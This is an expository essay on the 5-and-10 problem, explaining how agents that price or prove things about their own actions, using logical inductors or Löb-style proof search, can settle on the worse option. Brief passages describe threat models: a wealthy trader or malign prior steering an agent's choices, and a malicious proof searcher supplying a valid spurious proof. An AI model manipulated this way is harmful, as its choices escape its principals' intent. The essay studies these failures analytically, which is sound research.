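# How agents that reason about their own actions under logical uncertainty choose badly

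## The agent, its beliefs and its decision rule

The 5-and-10 problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent can take either 5 or 10 units of money. It wants as much money as it can get, and nothing else depends on the choice, so it should take the 10. But a computer program that knows its own source code and compares its options by working out what would follow from each can end up taking the 5.

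LessWrong's *5 and 10*, a short page on an online forum about reasoning, gives the faulty argument. The agent maximises money, so if it takes the 5, then 5 must be more money than 10. Taking the 5 is therefore the better option, and the agent takes it.

The middle step is fine, because a perfect maximiser would take the 5 only if 5 were more than 10. The problem is supposing that the agent takes the 5. A deterministic program's action on a given input is a fact about its code, as fixed as the product of 7 and 8, whereas a person who wonders about taking the 5 treats the choice as open. If the program takes the 10, then "the program takes the 5" is false in the way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false, and in classical logic a contradiction of that kind implies every sentence, including "5 is more than 10". The agent needs counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if it took an action,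 including an action it will not take, but logic alone supplies far too many of them.

An agent that has not yet worked out its own choice seems able to avoid this problem. As far as it knows, both actions are still possible, so it can assign them probabilities and estimate which outcomes each one makes likely. To do this, it must assign probabilities to facts that already follow from what it knows.

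### Uncertainty about a computation

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program an observer knows but whose output the observer cannot predict. The input may have come from a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case looking at the coin would settle the question. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the observer could work out without any new observation but has not had time to. The second case is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed.

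Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". A sensible person who can't compute the digit would give φ a probability of about 10%. But suppose φ is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since a true mathematical sentence follows from anything. Under the laws of probability, a sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies to every mathematical theorem, so the reasoner must already be certain of all of them.

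An agent's own next action belongs with the digit of π. It is the output of a known program that has not finished running.

### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a logical inductor, an algorithm that sets prices. Every sentence φ of a formal language has a share, worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. On each day n, the algorithm posts a price P_n(φ) at which anyone may buy or sell the share. That price serves as its probability for φ, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%.

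A program called a deductive process gradually reveals the truth by publishing a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Once φ is on the list, a share of φ is certain to be worth a dollar.

The traders are programs too. A trader's computing time on day n may grow only polynomially with n, and it outputs an order whose size depends on the prices up to that day. An order to buy 3 shares of φ at 40 cents and sell 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents. A trader can help correct prices even if it could never work out whether φ is true. For example, it can push the prices of φ and "not not φ" together by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one.

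Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices so that the market can settle. Suppose a sentence χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy χ below 50 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 50 cents or above, where it is false. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling, its orders are not zero at any price. Continuous orders must pass through zero, and the market can settle at the price where they do. When an agent reads the prices and bets on its own actions, the sentences about those actions resemble χ, because the prices help to make them true or false.

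A world is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient (polynomial-time) trader exploits it. For example, a market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not be a logical inductor, because a trader could buy one share a day, with a bounded sum at risk until the proof appeared, and from then on make a sure profit of 50 cents on every purchase.

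Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build a market that meets the criterion, and their construction gives traders wealth. They list all efficient traders and run many copies of each, one for every whole-dollar budget b. The copy of the k-th trader with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b). The algorithm scales down any order that could take a copy past its budget in some plausible world, and it shuts out any copy that has already lost its whole budget in such a world. Gains increase what a copy can stake later. On day n, the algorithm adds up the weighted orders and searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Over all days the combined gains stay below a dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would exploit it too, so none can. The order of the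 list is arbitrary and so, within limits, are the weights, so a builder can give one trader nearly all the starting wealth without violating the criterion.

This criterion implies that prices converge and, in the limit, form a coherent probability distribution. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems, the n-th theorem has a price near $1 by day n, even when its proof will take far longer to appear. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" ends up near 10 cents. But these results only describe the long run, and there is no useful bound on how long they take to hold. For example, someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still be a logical inductor.

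The results also depend on traders being able to profit by correcting a bad price, and profit counts only when published theorems rule out the worlds in which the trade loses. The traded sentence does not have to be proved or refuted. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and that a trader spends $5 on 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 of ψ at 30 cents. Once the theorem "φ or ψ" is published, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained even though neither sentence ever pays out. If no theorem ever constrains the value of a bet, nobody profits from moving its price, and the criterion guarantees little about that price.

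### Bets that a condition can cancel

A decision-maker wants to know how likely an outcome is given an action. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probability in the usual way, as a ratio of prices:

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

They cap the ratio at 1, because a young market may not yet have learned how "and" works. With "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, the uncapped figure would be 1,200%. If the price of ψ is zero they set the conditional probability to 1 for every φ, a convention that makes their proofs simpler. (An agent that took this literally would find any action with price zero perfect in every respect.)

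The ratio is the price of a conditional contract, which a trader can build from ordinary shares. Let ψ be "the agent opens the box" and φ be "the agent wins a prize". Suppose ψ costs 40 cents, "not ψ" costs 60 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents. The conditional probability of a prize, given that the agent opens the box, is then 30/40, or 75%. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and three quarters of a share of "not ψ" for 45 cents. Together these cost 75 cents and pay $1 if the agent opens the box and wins, nothing if it opens the box and doesn't win, and 75 cents if the box stays shut.

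| What happens | "φ and ψ" pays | ¾ share of "not ψ" pays | Total | Profit on 75 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the box, wins | 100 cents | 0 | 100 cents | +25 cents |
| Opens the box, no prize | 0 | 0 | 0 | −75 cents |
| Leaves the box shut | 0 | 75 cents | 75 cents | 0 |

In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues use in their proofs, the trader needs no money up front. It buys a share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells three quarters of a share of ψ, which also brings in 30 cents. The profit in each of the three rows is the same as in the other version.

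If the box stays shut, as in the last row, a trader who was sure it held a fortune and a trader who was sure it was empty both get their money back. Neither profits from the other, so neither gains influence over tomorrow's prices.

A theorem shows that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ gives another logical inductor, for the original axioms with ψ added. Prices conditional on an untaken action therefore inherit all the good properties of a logical inductor, but these properties are empty if the axioms refute the sentence ψ saying that the action is taken. The enlarged set of axioms is then inconsistent, and from some day onward no plausible world is left in which to count anyone's profits, so nobody can exploit the conditional market, whatever its prices are.

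Garrabrant and colleagues concede the point. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain exotic kind. After the proof, the strictly logical answer is that everything would follow. They see some reason to expect sensible conditional prices from an inductor before the refutation arrives, since the market must still allow for both possibilities, but they have no guarantee. An agent is in this position when it decides before anyone has computed its decision.

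### The naive rule

Now let the agent be a program A_n, one for each day n, whose output is 5 or 10. Let its utility be U_n = A_n/10, so that taking the 5 is worth 0.5 and taking the 10 is worth 1. The market prices sentences and not quantities, so the agent has to assemble an expected value out of prices. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues use

E_n(X) = (1/n) × [P_n(X > 0) + P_n(X > 1/n) + … + P_n(X > (n−1)/n)]

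Suppose that on day 10 the market assigns a probability of 70% to U = 0.5 and 30% to U = 1. The first five prices, from "U > 0" to "U > 0.4", are then 1 each, and the other five are 0.3 each. They sum to 6.5, and dividing by 10 gives an expectation of 0.65, the same as the usual formula 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1. The same calculation with conditional prices gives E_n(U_n | A_n = 5), the expected utility given that the agent takes the 5.

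The naive rule is to take whichever action has the higher conditional expectation:

A_n = 5 if E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10); otherwise A_n = 10.

The agent can use prices about its own action without an infinite regress, because the steps happen in order. The market computes the day's prices, the agent reads them and compares two numbers, and some time later the deductive process runs the agent's program and publishes what it did. There is still a loop, because the prices are about the action and also determine it. They therefore also determine which bets on the action will ever count.

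Suppose the market's conditional expectations of utility are 0.5 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10. The agent takes the 10 and receives utility 1, as forecast. If the expectations are instead 0.5 for the 5 and 0.2 for the 10, the agent takes the 5 and receives 0.5, also as forecast. Contracts conditional on taking the 10 are then refunded, so the traders who kept its estimate at 0.2 lose nothing. A trader with most of the wealth can therefore keep the agent taking the 5 forever by holding that estimate at 0.2.

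A logical inductor can assign a low conditional probability to U_n = 1 given A_n = 10, even though it follows from the definition of U_n that taking the 10 is worth 1. An efficient program can write that out for every n, and a logical inductor learns such patterns, but only in the sense that the difference between the two relevant prices shrinks towards zero. Suppose "A_n = 10" is priced at 0.1 cents and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" at 0.02 cents. The prices should be equal, but the logical induction criterion tolerates a gap of 0.08 cents on any given day as long as such gaps vanish in the long run. The conditional probability is the second price divided by the first, which is 20%. When the price of an action goes to zero, both prices can converge as the criterion requires while their ratio stays far below 1.

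The naive rule is evidential decision theory (EDT) with market prices as beliefs. EDT values an action by the outcome one should expect on learning that the agent takes it. Somebody else's forecast of the action can therefore count for or against the action, even though the action has no influence on the forecast. EDT's long-standing rival, causal decision theory (CDT), values an action by what it causes and holds fixed whatever the action cannot affect, so it treats a forecast already made as the same for every action.

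### Agents that consult proofs

Some agents look for proofs about their actions instead of prices. A sentence is provable in Peano arithmetic if it is the last line of a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. Such lists can be coded as whole numbers, so "S is provable in Peano arithmetic", usually written □S, is itself a sentence about whole numbers, and Peano arithmetic can prove things about it.

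Löb's theorem is the fact about □ that causes the most trouble:

If Peano arithmetic proves □S → S, then it proves S.

The premise □S → S means "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves this only for those S that it also proves, although anyone who trusts the axioms would expect to be able to prove it for every S. Taking S to be "0 = 1" gives Gödel's result that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

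The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is also provable, and so is "L is provable", because arithmetic can check proofs. Together, these make S provable. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves □L → □S. With the premise □S → S, it proves □L → S. This is equivalent to L, so Peano arithmetic proves L, hence □L, and hence S.

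For an agent, the relevant S has a form such as "if the agent takes the 10, it gets nothing". If the agent would avoid the 10 on finding a proof of S, then a proof of S would make S true, since a conditional with a false first half counts as true. That is the premise of the theorem, and it is how spurious proofs arise. A spurious proof is a valid proof that an action turns out badly, but its conclusion holds only because the agent, having found the proof, does something else. A logical inductor assigns market prices to sentences instead of relying only on proofs. Its price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" stays strictly below $1 even in the limit, while its price for "there is no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches $1 for any computable f, however fast f grows.

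### What counts as a failure

The most obvious failure is that the agent takes a worse action, as when it takes the 5 instead of the 10. An observer who knows what the 10 would have yielded can see this failure in the payoffs.

An agent can also take a good action while holding absurd beliefs about the alternatives. For example, it may take the 10 while its conditional expectation for the 5 is zero, when the 5 would in fact have yielded 0.5. This error appears in the agent's conditional expectations but not in its payoffs. It still matters, because the same procedure would have chosen the 5 if the absurd estimate had been for the 10 instead.

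Finally, the agent can earn less than it would have under another available policy, where a policy is a rule for how to act in every situation that may come up. This can happen even if every action was the best one by the agent's beliefs at the time and those beliefs were accurate. For example, a forecaster might pay a large bonus to any agent it expects to take the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 10 gets 10 each day but never gets the bonus. Whether that is a failure of the agent is open to dispute. A defender of CDT can answer that the bonus was already lost when the agent chose, and that an agent is not irrational just because somebody rewards a different kind of agent.

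## Valuing an action that is never taken: the trader with most of the wealth

Garrabrant (2017) reports in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that an agent that gets its beliefs from a logical inductor and decides by the naive rule can settle permanently on the 5. This happens with some logical inductors, although the agent ought to end up taking the 10, even if not on the first day.

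His agent is the program A_n from above, which follows the naive rule and has the utility U_n = A_n/10. He builds the inductor much like the one in the original paper and gives a single trader most of the starting wealth. Every day this trader spends its money on conditional contracts that hold the estimate for the 5 at about 0.5 and the estimate for the 10 at about 0. The agent compares the two estimates, takes the 5 and receives 0.5. The trader loses no money, because its bets on the 5 were accurate and its absurd bets on the 10 are void when the agent doesn't take the 10. It can therefore do the same the next day.

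### The accounts

Suppose the dominant trader has $100, and the other traders have $1 between them and act as one rival that values the 10 correctly. They trade a contract that pays U_n dollars if the agent takes the 10 and refunds the buyer's price if the agent takes the 5. (This contract is a bundle of one n-th of each of the conditional contracts on "U_n > 0", "U_n > 1/n" and so on.) Both sides stake all their money, the dominant trader betting as if the 10 were sure to yield 0 and the rival as if it were sure to yield 1.

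At a price of q dollars, a buyer can lose q on each contract and a seller can lose 1 − q. The rival can therefore afford 1/q contracts, and the dominant trader can back 100/(1 − q). The market settles where these are equal:

1/q = 100/(1 − q), so q = 1/101, or about 1 cent.

The rival spends its dollar on 101 contracts, and the dominant trader puts up $100 to cover them. The agent sees a value of 0.5 for taking the 5 and 0.01 for taking the 10, so it takes the 5.

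| Day | Dominant trader's stake against the 10 | Agent takes | Dominant trader gets back | Dominant trader's wealth | Rival's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 5 | $100 | $100 | $1 |
| 2 | $100 | 5 | $100 | $100 | $1 |
| 1,000 | $100 | 5 | $100 | $100 | $1 |
| 1,001, if something made the agent take the 10 | $100 | 10 | $0 | $0 | $101 |

On the last line, each of the rival's 101 contracts pays a dollar. The next morning the rival sets the prices, the estimate for the 10 rises to about 1, and the agent takes the 10 from then on. Taking the 10 once would end the failure, but an agent following the naive rule never does.

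The dominant trader can use the same $100 to defend its price for the 5, because the agent cannot take both actions and only one set of bets can count. That price needs little defence, because the rival agrees with it and any trader who disagreed would lose money. The agent takes the 5 every day, and the contracts settle at 0.5.

The rival can't do much. It has already spent its dollar on the 10. It could instead try to push the estimate for the 5 below 1 cent by selling contracts, but its dollar backs only about two contracts at 50 cents, which the dominant trader can easily buy. Any contract the rival sells below 50 cents loses money when the agent takes the 5. The rival also can't get rich on other questions first. Everyone except the dominant trader has $1 in total, so there is hardly anyone to win from, and the inductor's prices let all traders together gain less than a dollar over all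 time.

The dominant trader doesn't need to hold the price as low as 1 cent, because the agent takes the 5 as long as the estimate for the 10 is below 0.5. At a price just under 50 cents, the rival's dollar buys two contracts, and backing them costs the dominant trader about a dollar. The dominant trader therefore only has to match the rival's stake, which any trader with more than half of the money can do in this simple model.

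A cautious trader of this kind is also harder to get rid of. If the agent somehow took the 10, the trader would lose only $1, leaving it with $99 against the rival's $2. Each further trial doubles the rival's money, so after k trials the rival has 2^k dollars and the dominant trader has 101 − 2^k. After five trials the rival has $32 and the dominant trader has $69, which is still enough to hold the price down. After six, the rival has $64 and the dominant trader's remaining $37 is no longer enough. The number of times an agent must try an action to correct its estimate therefore depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders and how boldly the mistaken ones bet.

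In a real logical inductor, the traders' orders vary continuously with the price, and the traders need not stake everything they have. But the rival still faces the same limit, because the algorithm scales down any order that could cost a trader more than its budget.

### Why no trader exploits this market

The agent loses half a unit of utility every day compared with taking the 10. This loss does not mean that a market with such prices is exploitable, because Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation by the trader's gains, and no trader collects what the agent loses.

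On a given day n, before anyone has computed what the agent did, the rival's position has a different value in each kind of plausible world. The rival gains $100 if the agent takes the 10 and gets 1, loses $1 if the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing, and breaks even if the agent takes the 5. By the next day, the deductive process has output the theorem that the agent took the 5, which leaves only the last kind of world, and the rival bets again. Because each day's theorem rules out the hypothetical winnings before the next bet, they don't accumulate, and the rival's plausible net worth over all days stays between a loss of $1 and a gain of $100. To exploit the market, it would need plausible gains with no upper bound.

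This is why Garrabrant assumes that the deductive process determines A_n and U_n in time for day n + 1. If the results came later and later, contracts from many days would be open together, and the dominant trader would have to back all of them with the same $100. He notes that the trader could then use the trick on a sparser sequence of days, spaced so that each decision is resolved before the next bet.

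The criterion allows a builder to give one trader nearly all the starting wealth, so the dominant trader is consistent with the theorems about logical inductors. It shows that those theorems are not enough to make the naive rule work. The result establishes only that the agent fails with some inductors, and the same agent might take the 10 with others. To trust the agent, someone would need to know more about its inductor than that it satisfies the criterion.

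### What happens as the action becomes rare

The agent makes the problem worse by always taking the 5. For each n, "A_n = 5" is a theorem, since running the program proves it, and a simple program can list all these sentences. A logical inductor learns such sequences in a timely manner, so the price of "A_n = 10" falls towards zero. Calculating any probability conditional on taking the 10 means dividing by that price.

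The prices of "A_n = 10" and "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1" should be equal, but the theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about such relations, called affine provability induction, only makes the error shrink to zero and leaves the ratio of the prices free. Here is what an error of a tenth of a cent does as the action gets less likely:

| Price of "takes the 10" | Price of "takes the 10 and gets 1" | Probability of getting 1, given the 10 |
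|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 49.9 cents | 99.8% |
| 1 cent | 0.9 cents | 90% |
| 0.2 cents | 0.1 cents | 50% |
| 0.11 cents | 0.01 cents | 9% |

If the market values the 10 at zero in the remaining cases, the agent switches to the 5 as soon as the price in the first column drops below 0.2 cents. The error also shrinks with time, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it shrinks faster than the price.

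The dominant trader must keep the price of "takes the 10" slightly above zero. If the price were exactly zero, the convention for conditions priced at zero would set the estimate for taking the 10 at 1, and the agent would take it.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a forum post from October 2018, named the trick the "futarchy hack". Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that a government should adopt whichever policy betting markets predict will turn out best. In the post, an agent chooses among several models of how its action leads to an outcome. If the agent judged each model by the market's estimate of the utility of using it, a wealthy trader could bet down the estimate for one model so that the agent never used it. The trader would then get its money back and could repeat the move forever.

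The post works around this by multiplying each discrepancy by the probability that the agent uses the model in question. In the table above, a conditional probability that is 10 percentage points too low at a price of 1 cent and one that is 50 points too low at 0.2 cents both give a product of 0.1 cents. A wild estimate for an action the agent almost never takes therefore has almost no weight. This keeps bad conditional estimates from ruling a model out, but it does not make them more accurate.

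### Is the dominant trader a fair test?

A trader with 99% of the money is a strange assumption. William_S, commenting on Garrabrant's post, asked whether it represents the fundamental difficulty or whether the naive rule can also fail in other ways. Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to do something like worst-case analysis, such as assuming an adversarial trader with enough wealth. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but he called that a difficult question.

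Part of his reason was "the malignancy of the universal prior". The universal prior is a prediction scheme that weights every computable hypothesis by how short its program is. The worry is that some short programs might predict well for a long time, gain most of the weight, and then output whatever predictions steer the agent that relies on them. Similarly, a trader in a logical inductor, even one that no builder planted, could earn its wealth with good forecasts about other matters and later spend it to influence a price that is never checked against a result.

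The simple model above does not require a single trader either. A hundred traders with a dollar each would hold the price at 1 cent just as well, provided they all undervalued the 10. They need no plan or motive, only a shared mistake on the day when the agent first compares its options. Once the agent takes the 5, no contract on the 10 settles, so the mistaken traders lose no money to the others and nothing corrects the estimate. In answer to William_S, then, the extreme concentration of wealth seems to be a convenience of the proof. The failure requires that traders with most of the money be wrong about an action at a time when their mistake keeps the agent from taking it.

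William_S also proposed a fix. Whenever the agent faces a decision, the inductor could add traders with enough wealth to keep the probability of every action above some small number epsilon. The agent would then start each decision believing it might take any of its actions, without being forced to take any of them, and the problematic trader would lose its wealth.

Eisenstat didn't see how this would work, and the traders' gains and losses support his doubt. Suppose that an added trader keeps the price of "the agent takes the 10" at 5 cents by buying 20 shares a day for $1. The agent still takes the 5, because it chooses by the two conditional estimates, which are still 0.5 and 0.01, and not by that price. The dominant trader gets its stake back as before. The added trader's 20 shares are worthless the next morning, and its dollar has gone to whoever sold them, which could well be the dominant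 trader.

Somebody would have to give the added trader new funds every day. And a market that forever assigns a 5% probability to something that never happens is not a logical inductor, because a trader that sells one share a day earns 5 cents each time at a bounded risk. Eisenstat pointed out that the dominant trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the action now and then. It is not enough for the market to assign some probability to the action. Epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability, meets that condition but has a drawback of its own.

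The proposed floor under the action's probability helps when traders can profit from correcting a price without waiting for a trial. If the price of the action is 5 cents, an error of a tenth of a cent leaves the conditional probability at 98%, which is accurate enough for the agent to choose well. Traders can make this kind of correction in the 5-and-10 problem because what the 10 would yield follows from the definition of the utility.

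### When the payoff is already a theorem

Another commenter, cousin_it, made the related point that agents with a halting oracle don't need the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it has proved it will not take. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can determine whether any given program ever stops, and therefore whether any given sentence has a proof. This suggested to cousin_it that at least the first of Garrabrant's two obstacles comes from the approximation and not from what it approximates.

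Eisenstat agreed in the case of the 5-and-10 problem and described a modified inductor that solves it. Its prices on each day must respect "and", "or" and "not" exactly, whereas an ordinary inductor's prices do so only in the limit. Every sentence that the deductive process has already published must also have a price of exactly $1.

Suppose the process has published "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1", which has a short proof. Its price is $1, so the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n is not 1" is zero. The price of "A_n = 10" is the sum of the prices for its two cases, so it equals the price of "A_n = 10 and U_n = 1". The ratio of these two equal prices is the estimate for the 10, so that estimate is 1. This holds whether both prices are 50 cents or a millionth of a cent, and no amount of money can change it. The estimate for the 5 is exactly 0.5 for the same reason, so the agent takes the 10.

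Even in an ordinary inductor, the published theorem weakens the dominant trader, because its rival can no longer lose money in any plausible world by buying contracts on the 10. The budget rule therefore stops limiting the size of the rival's orders. But the two prices are still only approximately equal, and approximate equality may not be enough for an action with a tiny price.

The patch works only if the agent has the theorem in time. Eisenstat said that the construction is meant for decisions where the agent cannot prove what each action yields with the computing power available, and where one would like it to generalise from experience instead. The 5-and-10 problem is just an easy illustration of the construction.

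A small change to the problem gives a case of the hard kind. Suppose a box contains the 10 only if a long computation C_n outputs 1, and is otherwise empty. The computation takes all night, so nobody can finish it before the agent chooses. It outputs 1 on 95% of days, with no pattern that a fast program could find. Taking the box is worth 0.95 on average, while taking the 5 is worth 0.5.

The deductive process publishes the output of C_n every morning, whatever the agent did, so the market has plenty of data and learns to price "C_n outputs 1" at about 95 cents. What the naive rule needs, however, is the probability of that output given that the agent takes the box. These prices, in cents, are all consistent with one another:

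| | C_n outputs 1 | C_n outputs 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the box | 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| Agent takes the 5 | 94.999 | 4.901 | 99.9 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Given that the agent takes the box, the probability of finding the 10 in it is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. The agent therefore values the box at 0.01 and takes the 5. The prices in the table contradict no theorem published by the time of the decision, though a person could sensibly object that the computation has nothing to do with the agent's choice. The prices amount to the claim that C_n outputs 0 on exactly the days when the agent takes the box, and the agent has never taken it. A dominant trader can hold these prices as cheaply as before, and Eisenstat's two changes do not prevent this. He thought this kind of problem would require new ideas.

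### The agent's record

After 100 days of the original problem, the agent has taken the 5 every day and earned 50 units of utility, when it could have earned 100. It forecast 0.5 for the 5 each day and got 0.5, so its forecasts match every observed result perfectly. It also forecast 0.01 for the 10 each day, but because it never took the 10, that forecast was never tested.

The loss is easy to see in this example because the definition of the utility gives the value of the 10. In the box example, one has to look up the outputs of C_n and notice that they do not depend on the agent. If the contents were revealed only when the agent opened the box, there would be nothing to look up, and an agent that a dominant trader keeps away from a full box would have the same daily record as an agent that rightly avoids an empty one.

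Two checks on the prices are more informative. The first is to count the settled contracts behind each estimate, a hundred for the 5 and none for the 10. The second is to rerun the agent with the starting wealth spread differently among the traders. The estimates for the 5 will converge, because the results force them to. If the estimates for the 10 still differ between runs, with one inductor at 0.01 and another close to 1, then they reflect how the wealth was divided at the start.

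## The same failure with proofs, priors and real markets

An agent can make the same mistake without any market. Suppose it believes only theorems. It knows its own program A and a second program U, which pays it whatever amount A outputs. For each action, it looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the action leads to a particular payoff. It then takes the action with the higher proven payoff.

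*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses an agent of this kind. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory, but only the proof search matters here.) The agent can consult a halting oracle, so it learns at once whether a sentence has a proof. For each action, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one for which Peano arithmetic proves "if A takes this action, then U is this payoff".

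### How the agent proves that the 10 is worth nothing

Suppose the possible payoffs are 0, 5 and 10. The agent tries the payoff 5 first when it evaluates taking the 5, and the payoff 0 first when it evaluates taking the 10. The derivation then runs as follows.

1. Peano arithmetic proves "if A = 5, then U = 5" from the program U. The agent tries this payoff first, so it records 5 for the 5.
2. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A = 5". Then it also proves "A ≠ 10", since a program has only one output.
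3. A conditional with a false first half counts as true, so "if A = 10, then U = 0" follows from "A ≠ 10". Peano arithmetic therefore proves this conditional too.
4. The agent tries the payoff 0 first for the 10, so it records 0 for the 10.
5. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the 5. So if "A = 5" is provable, then A = 5.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the two programs and elementary facts about provability, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □(A = 5) → (A = 5).
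7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A = 5".
8. What line 2 supposed is therefore the case, and the agent records 0 for the 10 and takes the 5.

No line contains an error. "If A = 10, then U = 0" is true because A does not output 10. "If A = 10, then U = 10" also has a short proof from U alone, but the agent stops at the first payoff that has a proof, so it never reaches that proof.

Lines 1 and 4 depend on the search order. Without it, Peano arithmetic could show that a proof exists but not that the agent acts on that proof. Benson-Tilsen notes that these steps cannot always go through, since the agent could otherwise prove in the same way that it takes the 10, and Peano arithmetic would contradict itself. His general theorem about search orders gives these results for the 5-and-10 problem, if ties go to the 10:

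| First payoff tried for the 5 | First payoff tried for the 10 | Recorded for the 5 | Recorded for the 10 | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the middle row, the agent takes the right action but has a spurious proof that the 5 is worth nothing. This error does not show in its payoff.

Making the 10 the default does not protect it. The agent in *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes the 10 unless it finds a proof of a sentence that gives the 5 a higher payoff than the 10. Let S be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". If S has a proof, an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the 5. S is then true, because taking the 5 yields 5 and the condition A = 10 is false. So a proof of S would make S true, and by Löb's theorem S has a proof. The search order makes no difference, because any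 proof that favours the 5 leads to the same action. Searching longer does not help either, since the agent takes the 10 only if it gives up early.

An agent that acts on the shortest proof about its payoffs does better in this simple setting, since a direct proof from the definition of U takes only a few lines. But *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can be short too. If someone replaces U with a convoluted program that always gives the same payoffs as U, the direct proof has to work through the extra complexity. The spurious proof only has to show that the agent does not take the action, so it barely gets longer.

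An adversary can also supply the proof. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (the commenter cousin_it) describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and follows any valid proof that some action is best. A malicious proof searcher gives it a spurious proof, which passes the check because it is valid. The proof searcher chooses which of many true conditionals the agent sees, much as the dominant trader chooses which untested price the agent sees.

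### Adding a little uncertainty

*Embedded Agency* argues that this failure can occur even when an agent is unsure of its situation or its hardware, as real agents always are to some degree. An agent that is 95% sure it faces a 5-and-10 problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%.

Gurkenglas proposed a more careful version in the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*. The agent would choose a probability p of taking the 10, never exactly 0 or 1, and look for a proof of how its payoff depends on p. A false formula that makes the 10 worthless would give the wrong payoff even for an agent that almost always takes the 5, so the agent could not make the formula true by acting on the proof.

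Garrabrant answered with an example in which twin agents running the same program each face a 5-and-10 problem, and a checker gives both of them nothing if they act differently. An agent can prove that its twin acts as it does, which makes its expected payoff 5 + 5p. By Löb's theorem, it may also be able to prove that its twin takes the 5. Taking the 10 would then earn nothing, and the expected payoff would be 5 − 5p. If an agent with two conflicting formulas falls back on the 5, both twins take the 5, which is what the Löbian proof needs. Gurkenglas objected that the twins' small random chances are independent, so neither can prove that they will match exactly. Garrabrant's larger point was that the proposal separates the agent, whose action stays uncertain, from everything else, so a spurious proof can still be about something else, such as a copy of the agent.

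### The chicken rule

In 2011 Vladimir Nesov proposed a direct repair, known as the chicken rule: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Before looking for payoffs, the agent checks whether Peano arithmetic proves that the agent will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. Slepnev made this rule the first step of the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

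The rule blocks line 4 of the derivation. Suppose again that Peano arithmetic proves "A = 5", and hence "A ≠ 10". The agent now takes the 10 immediately and never records a payoff of 0. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that if "A = 5" is provable, then A = 10. Löb's theorem would require the conclusion to be A = 5, so it does not apply.

We still need to show that the agent records the right payoffs. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved "if A = 10, then U = 0". It also proves "if A = 10, then U = 10", so it would prove "A ≠ 10". The agent would then take the 10, making that theorem false. Anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic to prove only truths can therefore conclude that no spurious payoff has a proof and that the agent takes the 10. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness, so an agent that has only Peano arithmetic cannot reach this conclusion,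 and it takes the 10 without being able to prove that it will.

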